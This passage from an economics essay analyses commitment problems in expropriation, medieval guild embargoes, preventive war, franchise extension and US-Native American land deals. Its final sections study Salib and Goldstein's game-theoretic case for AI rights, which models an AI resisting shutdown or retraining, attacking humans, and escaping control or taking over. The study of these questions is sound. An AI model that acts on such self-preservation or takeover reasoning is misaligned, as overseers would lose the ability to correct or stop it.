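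Scarce land has a similar effect in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In their model, wages depend on whether automation replaces workers faster than investment makes the remaining workers more productive. If minerals or other fixed resources hold back investment, growth eventually stops and wages collapse. Korinek and Suh also find that slowing automation could bring workers large gains but would lower output.

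How soon any of this could happen depends partly on what machines cost. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of jobs that computer vision can already do, which estimates that hiring people will still make sense for decades even if the cost of automation halves every year. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes Restrepo's assumption that thinking and physical work are about equally hard to automate. If moving around and handling objects take far more computing power than thinking does, people could keep doing essential physical jobs and earning a share of income for a long time. This could last forever only if computing power stopped growing or no finite amount were enough to automate those jobs.

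An article published by Econlib in May 2026 argues that computing power will stay scarce because chips are nearing physical limits. It reports that running a system as good as GPT-3.5 became 280 times cheaper between 2022 and 2024, but calculates that transistors can become only about 140 times denser. But that figure is a ratio of lengths, so if transistors could shrink that much in both directions, about 20,000 times as many would fit on the same area. Even if chips stopped improving, better algorithms could still reduce the computing power needed to replace a worker, which in Restrepo's model would lower the worker's pay.

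*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models how people and AI work together in firms. In the model, AI about as capable as an average person can lower wages without reducing employment. Firms can copy the AI, so they produce more and the price of their output falls. Even when AI is better than human specialists, people can remain worth hiring if their pay falls far enough but still exceeds what they could get elsewhere. The model doesn't cover what would happen if AI kept improving after that point.

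Some jobs may be safe because customers want a person to do them. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle is much of what people pay to see. Horses kept such jobs in racing and pony rides, but far fewer horses do this work than once worked on farms and roads.

People may also have income that doesn't come from work. Restrepo shows that even if AGI did not increase the supply of land, total income from wages and land would still rise. He counts this as a gain for people because they own the land. If a family's rent rose from $50 to $250, the family would be poorer and its landlord richer. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to take what it can use, so owning land would not help. They disagree about whether the strong party would have to respect property, so both can be right about comparative advantage.

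## What makes a strong party keep its promises?

Even when a strong party gains more from trade than from robbery, the weak party has to trust it, because the strong party can promise to pay and then take everything once the goods are within its reach. If no court can punish the strong party for breaking its promise, and the gap in power stays the same, an agreement will last only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that each side prefers to keep it at every moment.

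Suppose the strong party gets 10 a year from trade. It could instead seize 100 now, but the weak party would never trade with it again, and it would get nothing afterwards. If the strong party's discount factor is d, trading forever is worth 10/(1 − d) to it today, as with the yearly incomes in the first section. Keeping the promise is at least as good as breaking it if that value is at least 100, so d must be at least 0.9.

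In general, let T be the strong party's yearly gain from trade, S what it gets by seizing everything now, and A what it gets in each later year after a seizure. It keeps its promise if

T/(1 − d) ≥ S + dA/(1 − d).

The next table changes one number at a time.

| Case | Lowest discount factor that sustains trade |
|---|---|
| Trade brings 10 a year, seizure brings 100, nothing follows | 0.9 |
| Trade brings 20 a year | 0.8 |
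| Seizure brings only 50 | 0.8 |
| The strong party gets 5 a year after seizure | 0.95 |
| The strong party gets 10 a year after seizure | None below 1 |

A weak party can therefore make itself safer by accepting worse terms. But no amount of patience will make the strong party keep its word if it can rob its partner and then earn just as much by finding another or running the business itself.

The agreement fails if both sides know when trade will end. Suppose it will stop after ten years. In the tenth year the strong party has no future trade to protect, so it will seize the 100. The weak party foresees this and stays away that year. That makes the ninth year effectively the last, so the weak party stays away then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. An uncertain end does less damage because it only lowers the discount factor, as a ruler's risk of losing power does.

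### An investor and a government

Thomas and Worrall (1990), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, apply this reasoning to a firm that invests in a foreign country. The government is the stronger party because it can expropriate the firm (seize its property) and no court can stop it. Each year the firm decides how much to invest, and the government then decides how much of the output to take. The investment wears out within the year, and the government can't run the business alone. If the government takes more than the two agreed, the firm never invests again.

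Suppose an investment of I produces output worth 10√I. Profit is highest when I is 25, which gives output of 50 and a profit of 25. Both sides have a discount factor of 0.8. The government could seize the 50, so the payments it expects from the firm must be worth at least 50 today, which means at least 10 a year. The firm keeps at most 15 a year, worth 75 today.

If the firm has to do the same thing every year, it does better to invest only 16. This lowers output to 40, but it also makes the business less tempting to seize, so a payment of 8 a year is enough to prevent seizure. The firm keeps 16 a year, worth 80.

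The firm can do better still by postponing the payments. Suppose it invests 16 in the first year and pays nothing, then invests 25 and pays 10 every year after that. In the first year the coming payments are worth 0.8 × 50 = 40 to the government, which is what it could seize. A year later they are worth 50, so the larger investment is safe. The government is as well off as it was when it received 8 a year, and the firm's profits are now worth 84.

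A firm that can dictate the terms will postpone payment for longer. The next table shows the firm's best plan, which is worth 90 to the firm and 26 to the government.

| Year | Investment | Output | Paid to the government | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 26.2 | 0 | 19.3 |
| 2 | 10.7 | 32.8 | 0 | 22.0 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 41.0 | 0 | 24.2 |
| 4 onwards | 25 | 50 | 10.2 | 14.8 |

Investment starts low because the payments that restrain the government are still three years away, and the government would seize any output worth more than 26.2. As the payments come closer, the firm can safely invest more. The firm cannot postpone the payments forever, because it would eventually owe more than it could earn and would do better to leave.

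The government's share of the profit rises from nothing to about 41 percent. The economist Raymond Vernon had already described this kind of shift as the "obsolescing bargain". He explained it by the money a firm has sunk into a country, which gives the government leverage over the firm. Thomas and Worrall show that the share can rise even when the firm has to invest again every year.

Risk makes the agreement harder to sustain. With steady output, the government needs a discount factor of only 0.5 for the firm to be able to invest 25 eventually. If output were 100 in half of all years and nothing in the others, the government would need a discount factor of two thirds, because it is most tempted to break the agreement in a good year. To keep the agreement going in such a year, the firm may have to promise the government more from then on, and in the model the promised amount never falls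 again.

The firm's threat never to return may also not be credible, since both sides would gain by starting again after a seizure. If the worst punishment the government faces is starting again on the firm's best terms, it needs a discount factor of about 0.71 instead of 0.5 to keep its promise.

### When governments expropriated

Between 1960 and 1976, governments in 76 poorer countries forced at least 1,535 foreign firms to give up ownership, according to figures Thomas and Worrall cite from the political scientist Stephen Kobrin. These firms made up 4.4 percent of the book value of foreign-owned business in those countries. Thomas and Worrall also report that between 1956 and 1972 governments took nearly 20 percent of foreign assets without compensation, mostly in Cuba. Other economists, citing the same source, put the share at about 11 percent.

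Many seizures followed a revolution, a change of government or independence, as in Cuba, Chile, Tanzania and Angola. A new government that wants foreign owners gone puts little value on their future investment, so the risk of losing it does little to deter seizure. But Kobrin found that ideology led to mass expropriation in only a small minority of the countries. Elsewhere, governments used expropriation as one of several ways to gain control over foreign firms.

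There were no major expropriations between 1978 and the late 1980s. Thomas and Worrall suggest that a glut of raw materials had made foreign businesses less attractive to seize. Contracts had also changed. In the 1970s, for example, the Andean Pact countries required new foreign firms to sell a 51 percent stake over 15 to 20 years. This resembles the rising share in the model, though the governments may have had political reasons for the rule. Governments can also take more without seizing anything, as Britain did when it raised its basic tax rate on North Sea oil from 45 percent in 1978 to 75 percent in 1982.

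None of this closely tests the model, in which a well-designed agreement never ends in seizure. The 1,535 cases show that the danger was real, but not whether firms that started small were safer. A study of the Mexican car industry also points the other way, suggesting that foreign firms gained bargaining power over time because local businesses came to depend on them and lobbied for them.

Outside punishment did not work well either. In 1962 the US Congress passed the Hickenlooper Amendment, which required the president to cut off aid to any government that took American property and did not take steps to settle the claim within six months. The United States invoked it only once, in 1963, after Sri Lanka nationalised the facilities of three oil companies. Sri Lanka had nothing more to lose once the aid was gone, and it took over nearly all the other petroleum distributors.

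### One merchant's boycott and a guild's embargo

Medieval rulers had a similar problem with foreign merchants. King Edward I of England observed in 1283 that poor protection kept many of them away. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) argue in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* that merchant guilds, associations with some power over their members' trade, helped rulers make believable promises. Avner Greif sets out the model in full in a later chapter, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*.

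Suppose x merchants bring a city trade worth 200x − x² a year. Trade is highest with 100 merchants, at 10,000 a year, or 100 per merchant. The city charges a toll of 7 percent and spends 6 percent on protecting the merchants and their goods, so it gains 1 percent, or 100 a year. Its discount factor is 0.9.

If the city leaves one merchant unprotected, it saves 6. He never returns, but the other 99 replace nearly all of his business, so trade falls only from 10,000 to 9,999. The city loses 0.01 a year from next year onwards, which is worth 0.09 today, so it gains by cheating him. If seven associates joined his boycott, the city would lose 0.64 a year, worth 5.76 today, and would still gain.

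If all the merchants stay away, the city loses 100 a year, which has a present value of 900. Cheating everyone for a year would save it at most 600, so it keeps its word. The guild has to find out about the abuse and tell all the merchants, since those in distant towns may not hear of it or may disagree about who was at fault.

News alone may not be enough, because an embargo makes each remaining merchant more valuable. With only 50 merchants, trade is worth 7,500, and each merchant's share is 150. Cheating one of them would save the city 9 but lose it about 1 a year, which is also worth 9, so the city can be trusted to protect up to 50 merchants who ignore the embargo. If 50 merchants ignore it, the embargo costs the city only 25 a year, worth 225, which is too little to deter it from saving 600.

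The guild therefore has to punish members who defy it. Many guilds had exclusive trading rights in their home towns, so an expelled member lost the right to trade there. Under Flemish rules of 1240, a merchant from Ypres or Douai who defied the guild could not sell, lodge or eat with the others, or ship his wool with theirs.

### What the embargoes achieved

The best evidence comes from German merchants in Bruges. In 1280, after repeated abuses, they and most of the other foreign merchants moved their business to Aardenburg. Bruges made a new agreement with them two years later, but then ignored the Germans' rights while respecting those of the other foreigners. The Germans' association in Bruges included only the merchants who were there, so it could not stop others from coming in their place.

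The German towns then learned to discipline one another. In 1284 they stopped selling food to Norway after Norwegians plundered a German ship, and they posted ships in the Danish straits to catch smugglers. Famine forced the Norwegians to make amends. Bremen had refused to join the embargo, so the other towns shut its merchants out of all their trading posts abroad.

From 1307 to 1309 the Germans imposed an embargo on Bruges by themselves, and this time the city kept the agreement that followed. They imposed another in 1358 through the Hansa, their league of trading towns. Bruges tried to break it by offering privileges to Cologne, a member town, but Cologne refused, and Bruges settled in 1360. As the model predicts, Bruges treated the German merchants better once their towns could enforce an embargo.

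Other embargoes were less successful. In 1340 the ruler of Tabriz, in Persia, confiscated the goods of many Genoese merchants, and Genoa banned trade with the city. Genoa took the ban seriously. When a sick merchant passed through Tabriz on his way home, his father had to explain the journey to the board of overseas trade, which acquitted the son because he had carried no goods. In 1344 the ruler promised compensation and the merchants returned, but people in Tabriz robbed them and killed many of them. A later ruler invited Italian merchants back but could not convince them they would be safe.

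Trade sometimes grew after a ruler guaranteed merchants' safety. Genoa's trade with North Africa never exceeded 500 lire a year before an agreement in 1161, and rose to more than 1,000 afterward. But Greif attributes the ruler's good faith in this case to his political alliance with Genoa, so the growth is not evidence that the threat of an embargo protected the merchants.

### Did guilds mainly protect monopolies?

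Dessí and Ogilvie (2004), in *The Political Economy of Merchant Guilds*, reject this account of why guilds arose. Most merchant guilds were local associations with a monopoly granted by their own ruler, and only a minority set up branches abroad. The embargo model cannot explain the local guilds, because any ruler strong enough to rob local merchants could also punish them for a boycott.

Some historians find no evidence that trade became safer when rulers gave guarantees to guilds instead of individual merchants. Rival guilds often fought each other or attacked foreign traders, so guilds were themselves a source of danger. Merchants abroad also relied on military force from home. After the ruler of Ceuta confiscated Genoese goods in 1231, the Genoese fleet attacked him.

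Dessí and Ogilvie think rulers supported guilds because they were a good way to raise money. Suppose a tax on trade could bring in 100 in a good year and 40 in a bad one, and the two are equally likely. The ruler cannot tell which kind of year it was, so a tax collector can always claim it was bad and hand over 40. A guild with a monopoly can pay 30 in advance and 40 at the end of the year, which gives the ruler 70. The guild can afford this because its monopoly earns 70 a year on average. A poor tax collector could not pay the 30 in advance. Consumers pay for the arrangement through higher prices in good years.

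Greif asks why powerful rulers would help foreign merchants organise if guilds only increased the merchants' bargaining power. Dessí and Ogilvie answer that foreign guilds, like local ones, paid for their privileges with money, loans and military help. In *The Economics of Guilds*, Ogilvie adds that Amsterdam barred merchant guilds altogether from around 1500, when it was becoming Europe's greatest trading city. So by then, at least, a city could attract merchants without guilds.

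*Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* (von der Fehr and Harbord, 2011) makes another criticism of the embargo model, which assumes that a city saves the average cost of protection when it cheats a merchant. The hundredth merchant in the example adds only 1 to total trade. If protecting him costs 6 percent of that, the city saves 0.06 by cheating him but loses future income worth 0.09, so his own boycott is enough to deter the city. The original result still holds if the city can seize his goods, as the ruler of Tabriz did.

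Von der Fehr and Harbord also point out that merchants usually imposed embargoes when a city refused to pay compensation. They show that a demand for compensation can give each merchant a reason of his own to join the embargo, so the guild may not need to punish anyone, though it still needs to limit its membership.

The two accounts of guilds are partly compatible, because a guild that can stop its members trading with a dishonest city can also stop them undercutting one another. Greif accepts that the Hansa later used its strength to crush competing traders. The case of Bruges is good evidence that organised merchants could force a city to keep its promises, but it doesn't show that guilds in general existed for this purpose or made trade safer overall.

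### What protects the weak party

Ertürk (2010) argues in *Asymmetric Power and the Commitment Problem of the Powerful* that the strong can also benefit when the weak can retaliate. A shopkeeper who charges extra for umbrellas in a storm makes a quick profit but loses customers later. He might have earned more in the long run if fear of their reaction had restrained him. Ertürk adds that this restraint depends on repeated dealings and on the two sides being roughly equally able to punish each other.

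Organisation helps weak parties punish a strong one only if they can withhold something it wants and stay out of its reach while they do so. If the strong party no longer needs anything from them, even a well-organised embargo does it no harm. Foreign merchants could stay at home, but English guilds could not escape their own king. Henry VIII dissolved guilds in the 1530s and 1540s, partly because he wanted their property, and only about a quarter of those that existed in 1500 survived to 1600.

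When strong parties compete, the weak can leave one for another. Around 1050 the Muslim ruler of Sicily charged Jewish merchants a tariff of 10 percent instead of the 5 percent that Islamic law allowed. They sent their goods to Tunisia, and he removed the extra charge after a year. The weak lose this protection if the strong agree not to compete, or if a government stops the weak from moving, as Russia's did with its peasants.

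A ruler's rivals at home can protect his subjects too. In *Proprietary Public Finance, Political Competition, and Reputation* (Grossman and Noh, 1988), a selfish ruler is more likely to stay in power if his subjects expect low taxes, so he sets a lower rate than the one that would raise the most money. The rivals have to be outsiders, not factions that take turns in office and share the proceeds.

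However, competition cannot push the tax below the lowest rate that people will believe. Suppose the harvest is worth 100, and the ruler has a 90 percent chance of keeping power each year but is otherwise perfectly patient. If he taxes at 10 percent, his expected revenue is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, just enough to stop him from taking the whole harvest. Nobody would believe a promise to tax at 5 percent. If he had only a 60 percent chance of keeping power, the lowest believable rate would be 40 percent. A ruler whom nobody can replace has the best chance of collecting future taxes, but no rival forces him to lower them.

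A strong party can be led to treat one partner well by the fear of losing others. Suppose it has ten partners, earns 10 a year from trading with each, and could seize 100 from any of them. If robbing one made the other nine leave the next year, it would get 190 this year and nothing later, while honest trade brings in 100 a year. It would keep its word at any discount factor above about 0.47, compared with 0.9 if it had only one partner. But if it can rob all ten at once, it gets 1,000, and the threshold returns to 0.9. Reputation also gives no protection when the strong party has only one partner, or when the others have no choice but to deal with it.

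A weak party can also protect itself by contributing something that a seizure would destroy. According to Thomas and Worrall, firms have used technology that is hard to run without their help, or put different stages of production in different countries. Other firms hold back part of an investment. Imperial Oil cancelled its Cold Lake tar sands project in Canada in 1981, and the project later resumed in six stages. One executive explained, "We want to make sure the incentives are still there."

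This protection can work even with a single strong party that doesn't care about its reputation. If 95 of the 100 it hoped to seize depended on the weak party's willing help, seizure would bring only 5. Trade brings 10, so the strong party would keep its promise even in a year it knew would be the last. But it would lose this reason to keep its promise if it could do the work itself, or could force the weak party to keep helping at little cost.

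## What happens to the arrangement when the power gap widens?

In the previous section's examples, the strong party did not grow stronger over time. If the gap is growing, a strong party that is happy to keep a promise today may gain by breaking it next year, and both sides may foresee this. War is most likely when the side that is about to fall behind is still strong enough to resist.

### Fighting before it is too late

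In the bargaining game to which Powell added war, each side's chance of winning stays the same throughout the talks. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* also considered what happens when that chance changes. Powell took this up in a later article, *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), and showed that several apparently different causes of war have the same structure. A commitment problem arises when a bargain both sides want fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it.

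Suppose two sides have 100 units to divide each year for two years. The declining side has an 80% chance of winning a war this year but only a 30% chance next year. If they fight, each side loses 10 units, and the winner takes everything from then on. Both sides know these numbers and value next year as much as this one.

If the declining side fights now, it can expect 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150. If it waits, the rising side can offer it the whole 100 this year. But next year the rising side could get 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 by fighting, so it will leave the declining side no more than 40. Waiting is worth at most 140, so the declining side attacks, and the war destroys 20 that the two could have shared.

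Both sides would do better than by fighting now if the rising side gave up this year's 100 and kept a promise to hand over 55 next year. The declining side would get 155 instead of the 150 it can expect from a war, and the rising side would get 45 instead of 30. But next year the rising side would want at least 60, and nobody could hold it to the promise.

More generally, let T be the value today of everything there is to divide. Let D and R be what a war now is worth to the declining and the rising side, N what a war next year will be worth to the rising side, and d the discount factor. By waiting, the declining side can get at most T − dN, so it fights if D > T − dN. Subtracting R from both sides and rearranging gives

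dN − R > T − D − R.

The left side is how much the rising party's position improves if the other party waits, which is 60 − 30 = 30 in the example. The right side is what a war now would destroy, which is 20. In the next table, only the declining party's chance of winning next year changes.

| Chance of winning next year | Most it can get by waiting | Value of war now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 170 | 150 |
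| 0.5 | 160 | 150 |
| 0.4 | 150 | 150 |
| 0.3 | 140 | 150 |
| 0.1 | 120 | 150 |

The arrangement can survive a fall in one side's power from 0.8 to 0.5, because the declining side can take compensation in advance. If its power falls below 0.4, one year's concessions cannot make up for the loss. The speed of the decline therefore matters as well as its size, since a slow decline gives the two sides time to renegotiate.

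Sometimes a concession itself shifts the balance of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded islands and border territory from Finland. Fearon suggests that the Finns refused, and fought a much larger country, partly because giving up this land would have made it harder to resist the next demand.

Thucydides similarly attributed the war between Athens and Sparta to the growth of Athenian power and the alarm this caused in Sparta. Some historians also attribute the outbreak of war in 1914 to Germany's fear of Russia's growing power. These explanations are hard to test, because leaders who want a war for other reasons can also claim that time is running out.

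### When the declining side cannot fight

A very weak party may see its position getting worse and be unable to respond. Suppose it has a 4 percent chance of winning the same two-year dispute. Fighting now would bring it 0.04 × 200 − 10 = −2, which is worse than surrendering everything. It waits because it can't credibly threaten to fight if it isn't compensated for its coming decline.

If nothing changed, the strong party would leave the weak party up to 14 out of 100 next year. Of that, 4 reflects the weak party's chance of winning a fight, and 10 reflects what the strong party would lose by fighting. But suppose the weak party's chance of winning falls to 1 percent, and better weapons reduce the strong party's expected losses from 10 to 1. The strong party will then leave it at most 2. The two sides remain at peace, but the weak party loses most of what peace used to protect.

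A widening power gap can start a war between near equals. When the gap is already extreme, further widening instead worsens the weak party's terms, unless it can obtain something that the strong party cannot later take back.

### Giving up the power to break a promise

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson studied bargaining between a rich elite that controls the government and a poor majority that can occasionally organise a revolt, in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) and *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). The elite, as the stronger party, can prevent a revolt by promising to share its wealth, but it has no reason to keep sharing once the threat of revolt has passed.

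Suppose a successful revolution is worth 100 to the poor, the elite can pay them up to 20 a year, and the discount factor is 0.9. The poor expect to be paid only in years when they could revolt. If that is every second year on average, the payments are worth 20 now and 90 in future, which is enough to prevent a revolution. If they could revolt only one year in ten, the future payments are worth 18 and the total is 38, so they do better to revolt while they can.

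The elite can prevent this by giving the poor the vote. If the vote secures the poor 12 a year, even in years when they couldn't revolt, it is worth 12/(1 − 0.9) = 120 to them. The elite lose a good deal by extending the vote, but less than they would lose in a revolution. Oddly, this implies that people who are dangerous only occasionally are more likely to get the vote than people who are dangerous all the time. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, with its strong socialist movement, introduced welfare programmes long before it became a full democracy.

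A transfer of power is credible only if it is hard to reverse. In the example, an elite that expected no further revolts would gain from a coup that cost it less than 120. The vote protects the poor better if they also have parties and unions, or if soldiers would refuse to fire on them. Acemoglu and Robinson think that some countries have swung between democracy and dictatorship because coups cost little and the rich had a lot to lose from democratic taxes.

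Lord Grey, who led the British government that widened the franchise in 1832, said he wanted to prevent a revolution, which fits this theory. Lizzeri and Persico (2004) argue instead, in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, that much of the elite itself wanted more voters, because politicians with small electorates spent money on favours rather than on public services such as clean water. If so, the reform is weaker evidence that a strong party will bind itself under threat.

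Acemoglu and Robinson's answer is also of limited use to an extremely weak party. The elite gives up power because the poor are briefly able to hurt it. If there were never any chance of a revolt, the elite would have no need to promise anything.

### Treaties and raids in North America

For decades, the United States usually acquired Native American land by treaty, even where settlers badly wanted it. Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney asked why in *Raid or Trade?* (1994), which treats the choice between buying land and seizing it as a comparison of costs. The settlers and their government, the stronger party, grew stronger still over the nineteenth century as they gained people, weapons and soldiers.

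In a hypothetical case, a piece of land is worth 100 to settlers and 40 to the tribe that holds it. The settlers would win a fight with probability 0.8 but lose 50 in the process, so fighting is worth 0.8 × 100 − 50 = 30 to them. The tribe would lose 5, so fighting is worth 0.2 × 40 − 5 = 3 to it. Any price between 3 and 70 is better for both than fighting.

If the government sends an army and taxpayers elsewhere pay nine tenths of the settlers' cost, a raid is worth 80 − 5 = 75 to the settlers. They will then pay no more than 25 for the land, even though the fight would be as destructive as before.

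Anderson and McChesney argue that the United States turned from treaties to fighting with Native American tribes as its standing army grew. In the early republic, settlers who wanted land often had to fight for it in local militias. The Mexican War and then the Civil War brought a larger standing army, whose officers could gain promotions and bigger budgets from fighting. The army grew from about 8,500 soldiers in 1845 to about 25,000 in 1875. Treaties were more common than battles in the first decades of the nineteenth century, but battles became far more common after mid-century. Congress ended treaty-making with tribes in 1871.

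Cheaper fighting only partly explains the battles. In the example, the army lowers the highest price the settlers will pay from 70 to 25, but the tribe would still accept 25 rather than fight, so treaties should have offered the tribes less instead of giving way to war. Anderson and McChesney add other reasons why bargaining failed. The two sides could misjudge each other's strength, and on the Plains, where people moved over large areas, a leader who signed a treaty often could not bind everyone who used the land. The government often could not, or would not, hold settlers to the terms.

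The timing is also weak evidence of cause. The army grew while settlers were reaching the Plains, and fighting there was itself a reason to keep more soldiers. California is a partial exception to the army explanation, because volunteer militias did much of the killing there in the 1850s. But the state and then the federal government paid much of the militias' costs, so California still fits the broader point about who pays.

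Historians have a more basic objection, that many of the treaties were hardly trades. In *How the Indians Lost Their Land* (2005), Stuart Banner places most of the transfers between conquest and contract. Settlers and their governments usually obtained some form of consent, but they increasingly controlled the rules under which tribes gave it. In 1823 the Supreme Court held that tribes could sell their land only to the government, so they could not look for a better offer.

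A comparison of treaties with battles can hide coercion because it counts treaties like the Treaty of New Echota as trades. A small group of Cherokees signed that treaty in 1835, against the wishes of the nation's elected leadership. The army used it to drive out the rest, and thousands died.

The U.S. seizure of the Black Hills, in what is now South Dakota, is a clearer case of a promise broken because power shifted. In 1868, after Lakota fighters had forced the army to agree to abandon its forts along the Bozeman Trail, the United States signed a treaty that reserved the hills for the Sioux. The treaty required three quarters of the adult men to sign any later sale for it to be valid. An army expedition reported gold there in 1874. War followed in 1876, and Congress took the hills the next year with the signatures of about a tenth of the men. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of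 compensation, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land.

### Contracts between people and AI

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein apply the commitment problem to people and AI. They focus on AI systems that have goals people don't share, can plan, and are moderately powerful, meaning as capable as people, give or take a wide margin. Such a system would have some chance of escaping human control but would risk a lot in an all-out conflict.

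Under present law, an AI system is its developer's property. A company has good reason to switch off or retrain a system that pursues goals of its own, because a more obedient system could use the same computing power. A system that foresees this has reason to resist, and to attack anyone who would help the company. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither attacked than if both did.

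| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking brings 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if it does not. So both attack and get 1,000 each. An attack by humans includes shutting the system down or retraining it. The numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on how they rank. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit, and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

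Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, since it already expects to be shut down. Humans might instead give it a right not to be shut down, deleted or given new goals, though they could still make it work for them nearly all the time. Salib and Goldstein model this arrangement as a transfer of 1,500 from humans to the AI when humans exploit it and it obeys.

| | AI attacks | AI obeys |
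|---|---|---|
| Humans exploit AI | 1,000, 1,000 | 3,500, 1,500 |
| Humans leave AI alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

When humans exploit the AI, it now does better by obeying, and humans do better by exploiting it than by leaving it alone. Neither side wants to change course, so the right appears to have stopped the war. But if humans became kinder and left the AI to its own goals, it would gain by attacking them.

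The arrangement also depends on exact numbers. The transfer has to be more than 1,000, or the AI will attack, and it has to leave humans more than 3,000, or they will stop exploiting it. Suppose a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. A transfer of 1,000 would then leave humans with only 2,999, so no transfer could meet both conditions.

Even when a suitable transfer exists, the AI may not believe it will last. Its owners give something up whenever they treat it better, so they always have a reason to take back any right they grant. If people also expect AI to become more powerful, they are in the position of the declining side in Powell's model and may prefer to attack while they still can, and the AI can foresee this.

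### How small deals could change the game

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which corporations already have. An AI and a government couldn't rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. But a court could enforce a contract in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for some computing power. The AI would need property rights to keep what it earned, and protection from deliberate damage so that people could not use threats to get a better price.

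In the model, each small deal gives each side a payoff of 3. An attack yields at most 5,000 and ends all trade, so after 1,667 deals a side has gained more from honest trade than it could from any attack. Unlike a right not to be shut down, a contract leaves neither side worse off on balance, so both have a reason to keep the system going.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say in a footnote that including it would generally just mean that more deals were needed. This is wrong if the parties discount the future too heavily, because then no number of deals is enough. With a discount factor of d from one deal to the next, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − d), which reaches 5,000 only if d is at least 0.9994. With one deal a day, that requires a yearly discount factor of about 0.8. With one deal a year, it requires a yearly factor of 0.9994, and hardly anyone is that patient. The proposal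 therefore needs trade that is large or frequent compared with what an attacker could seize.

The article's appendix gives a three-round version in which an attack brings 10 and three honest deals bring 12. This treats 10 as the attacker's total, even if it has already earned 8 from the first two deals. If the attacker could keep those earnings, an attack in the last round would bring its total to 18, and cooperation would unravel from the end, as in the previous section's ten-year example. Salib and Goldstein do say elsewhere that their peaceful outcome requires trade with no fixed end.

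Even with unlimited trade, war remains possible, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking first. Salib and Goldstein accept this and describe the new game as a stag hunt, in which cooperation is best for both sides but only if each trusts the other to cooperate. They recommend granting the rights early, while people could still dominate AI easily. Giving up some profit then would be a costly signal that people meant to trade. Granting the rights early would also change what judges, police and companies do by default, which matters because laws change slowly.

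Some evidence suggests that trade favours peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other had less religious violence, and in an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Most, but not all, research on trade between countries supports the same conclusion. None of this evidence comes from a case in which one trading partner was rapidly becoming able to do without the other.

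### If AI keeps getting stronger

Salib and Goldstein do not claim that contracts would restrain an AI of unlimited power. If it could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing and had no use for human work, it would have no reason to trade. For systems that powerful, they write, "We are dead either way." They argue that an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach this point, for two reasons.

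Even a much stronger side has some reason to settle, because conflict would bring losses. An AI could ignore those losses only if it were almost certain to win and could do so before people destroyed what it wanted. Comparative advantage can also give the stronger side a reason to trade. An AI that is short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its machines, because doing the work itself would use chips it needs for something more valuable. If it were short of energy instead, people would be competing with it for what it needed most, and it would gain by taking their power supply.

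Salib and Goldstein expect that more capable AI might remove such a shortage, for example by inventing fusion power. That would help only if the AI left people enough energy to live on. They also say people could earn a good living from this trade, but that depends on the limits discussed in the section on comparative advantage.

A reader of the LessWrong post *AI Rights for Human Safety* asked whether AI with property rights would soon own everything. The reply was that much depends on whether people keep an advantage in producing something, with the example of manufacturing, whose share of the economy fell as factories became more productive. The example shows that a very productive sector can shrink as a share of spending, but not who would own the land or the power stations. Salib and Goldstein themselves say that trade in existing resources protects people only until those resources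 have changed hands, after which the peace depends on human labour.

They also claim that contracts avoid the danger of preventive war, because trade makes both sides richer. Whether contracts avoid it depends on how much trade adds. Suppose 100 is at stake now and 900 later. In a war now, each side would have an even chance of winning and 20 percent would be destroyed, so war would be worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 400 to each. Later, the AI would win with probability 0.95 and only 2 percent would be destroyed, so war would be worth about 838 to the AI.

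Without trade, people can get at most 1,000 − 838 = 162 by waiting, so they should attack now. Trade would change this only if it gave people at least 238 more. If the AI could dictate the later terms, people would get only what a hopeless war would bring them. Trade can therefore avert a preventive war, but if the shift in power is large, it has to be very valuable to the weaker side.

While people can still easily switch a system off, "attacking now" may mean only refusing to deploy it. That makes waiting for better ways to control its goals more attractive than it appears in the first table. Salib and Goldstein set aside a ban on dangerous systems because they think it would face serious political and practical barriers. They ask what to do if such systems emerge anyway.

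In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, the elite gives up power that it could otherwise use to break its promise. The AI rights that Salib and Goldstein propose restrain people, who are strong now, but the promise that matters later is the AI's. Salib and Goldstein concede that rights could make matters worse if a moderately powerful AI used its earnings to become powerful enough not to need people. People would then have no chance of winning a conflict that they might have won earlier.

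They therefore want rights to come with duties. An AI would not be allowed to improve its own abilities without human oversight, or to buy weapons or political influence. It would have no general right to privacy or to copy itself. Since an early violation might do no immediate harm, they would set the penalty by how much the violation helped the AI become ungovernable. An AI that owns property can be fined, but fines deter it only while it has more to gain from keeping the property system than from overthrowing it.

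Another approach is to ensure that AI would still lose a lot in a conflict. Salib and Goldstein suggest an emergency system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI attacked, which would hurt AI badly and people less. A switch that only sometimes worked could also help. If it had a 50 percent chance of stopping an attack worth 5,000 and leaving the attacker with nothing, the expected value of attacking would fall to 2,500, and half as much trade would be enough to prevent it.

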